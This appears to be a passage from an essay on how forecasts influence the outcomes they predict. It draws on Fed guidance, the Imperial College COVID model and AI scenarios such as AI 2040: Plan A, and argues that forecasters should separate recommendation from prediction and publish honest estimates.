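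In December 2012, the Federal Reserve made its guidance clearer by saying it would keep rates near zero at least while unemployment stayed above 6.5% and expected inflation stayed at or below 2.5%. The guidance described what the bank would do in different circumstances, much as a conditional table does.

AI companies could make the same distinction. Altman called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" of OpenAI, according to the Irish Examiner, and warned that the company might fail to reach it. Calling this a goal is clearer than predicting it, because investors and governments then know that OpenAI is trying to make it happen. It is weaker than an Odyssean promise, because a company cannot guarantee a discovery the way a central bank can set interest rates.

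Epidemiologists faced the opposite problem in 2020, when a forecast helped prevent the deaths it projected. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to control the coronavirus, a scenario the team called unlikely. The British government announced a lockdown a week later. Philippe van Basshuysen and three other philosophers argued in 2021 that the model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They concluded that such influence can make a model's predictions inaccurate, but that a model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic.

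This idea is risky because any failed prediction of disaster could count as a success. Italy's crowded hospitals would have alarmed the British government without a model, and many people were already staying at home. The Imperial team also modelled different policies, which allows a fairer check. Under the strictest policies, it projected deaths in the tens of thousands or lower over two years, whereas the United Kingdom passed 100,000 deaths in January 2021. The comparison is rough because the real restrictions began later and were lifted and reimposed differently. Still, people who cited the 510,000 as proof of exaggeration were comparing the outcome with the wrong scenario.

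### Prediction and recommendation in *AI 2040*

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They said they were "emphatically" not doing this and hoped their scenario would not come true. But they could not control how readers responded, and when Vance discussed the scenario, he worried about losing to China.

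In July 2026 the group published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect, and companies publish their AI research so that dozens of them catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on making it safe. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live well on a "citizen's dividend".

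The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends adopting the plan, but it also predicts the effects. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the American government makes only good decisions because the story requires it, while other governments are supposed to behave as they really would. He adds that, "just for narrative flow", superintelligence arrives soon after people hand some powers to AI in 2040, so the date in the title is partly a storytelling choice.

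Some readers recognised that the document was a plan. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it normative, meaning that it describes what people ought to do, and criticises it on those terms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal pauses software while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so if the deal then collapsed, AI would improve far faster than it would have without a deal. The plan's answer is that governments would destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, suggests that one plainly absurd premise is reason enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd, and finds such a premise in the economics. He can fairly judge the economic growth as a prediction, but an error there would not show that inspecting data centres is a bad idea.

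Other readers confused the recommendation with a forecast. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. That would be a strong objection to a forecast, but a recommendation can be good even if few people will follow it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the chance of something like Plan A happening was estimated at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

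Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists confusing prediction with aspiration among the ten most common criticisms of Plan A, and reports that many people struggled to tell the two apart. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had commented on drafts, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which the writers had included for realism. The policy researcher Séb Krier complained that such scenarios blur description, prediction and values into one story, and that their detail makes them seem more coherent than they are. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project rejected most of his criticisms but wrote of this one, "we do wish we could have done better here".

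Nobody has surveyed readers, but these reactions suggest that a label on the whole scenario was not enough. The group also published a supplement to sort out its assumptions, but few people who read only a summary will see it. Marking each major event in the text as recommended, predicted or invented for the story would help more, although it would make the story worse. Another solution is to keep predictive and prescriptive scenarios separate. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios, with some of each kind.

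### Recording influence

Forecasters can respond to the charge that forecasts cause what they predict by publishing a short statement of expected influence. It would cover who is likely to read the forecast, what they might do and how much this could change the outcome. For example, a group could write, "We expect some investors to read this. We think publication raises the chance of AGI by 2030 by less than one percentage point, and we don't know whether regulators will react." For most surveys, an accurate statement would be that publication will hardly change the outcome. AI forecasters rarely publish such statements, perhaps because the effect is so hard to estimate and because a group that announces its influence on history can sound as if it is advertising.

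Readers could later use a public log to check whether the statement was right. The AI Futures Project already does part of this by publishing roughly quarterly updates that list how its dates have moved and why. It also revises its grades. In July 2026 it added a note that the measurable progress it had put at 65% of *AI 2027*'s pace was closer to 75%. Outsiders can keep records too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to archived predictions, such as Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code.

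Forecasters lack a record of who used a forecast and for what. An entry might note that a minister cited the forecast, or that a utility put it in a planning document. Forecasters will hear mostly about flattering uses, so an independent organisation should keep the log. Even a simple log would prevent some confusion. For example, Timewell (2026), a company's guide to *AI 2040* for executives, gives the chance of Plan A as 3–15%, whereas the interview gives 5–20%. A dated entry would show whether the forecasters had changed their minds or had answered a different question.

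### Whether reflexive forecasters can stay honest

The strongest objection to all this is that forecasters who think about the effects of their numbers will start choosing numbers to get the effects they want. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 but publishes 30% for fear of starting a race. Readers who find out will have to guess what the forecaster really believes every time a new figure comes out. The temptation is greater for a forecaster who counts changing events as a kind of success, as van Basshuysen and his colleagues suggest for epidemic models.

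Forecasters can disclose that a forecast might influence events without changing the estimate. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% can publish that figure and add that it might encourage a race. Forecasters may also allow for people's reactions by publishing a fixed point, a figure they still believe once everyone has read it. A simple test is whether they would take either side of a bet at the published odds after publication. A forecaster who published 30% to avoid encouraging a race, but still believed 50%, would fail this test.

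A forecaster who fears the effects of an honest estimate can publish it with an argument against racing, show it only to regulators or say nothing. Silence and secrecy can also mislead people, and the choice of what to forecast is never neutral, but none of these options requires a false number. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim of *AI 2040* was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. Leaving persuasion to others makes it easier for forecasters to resist the temptation to distort their estimates, though the AI Futures Project both forecasts and campaigns.

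Schneider, the climatologist who wanted probabilities attached to emissions scenarios, described this temptation in 1989. He told a magazine that scientists who want public support feel pressure to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts, and that each has to balance being effective against being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both." Opponents of climate policy quoted him for decades, often without that last sentence, as evidence that climate scientists exaggerate, though he had only described the pressure to do so. A forecaster caught publishing 30% while believing 50% would give critics much better evidence.
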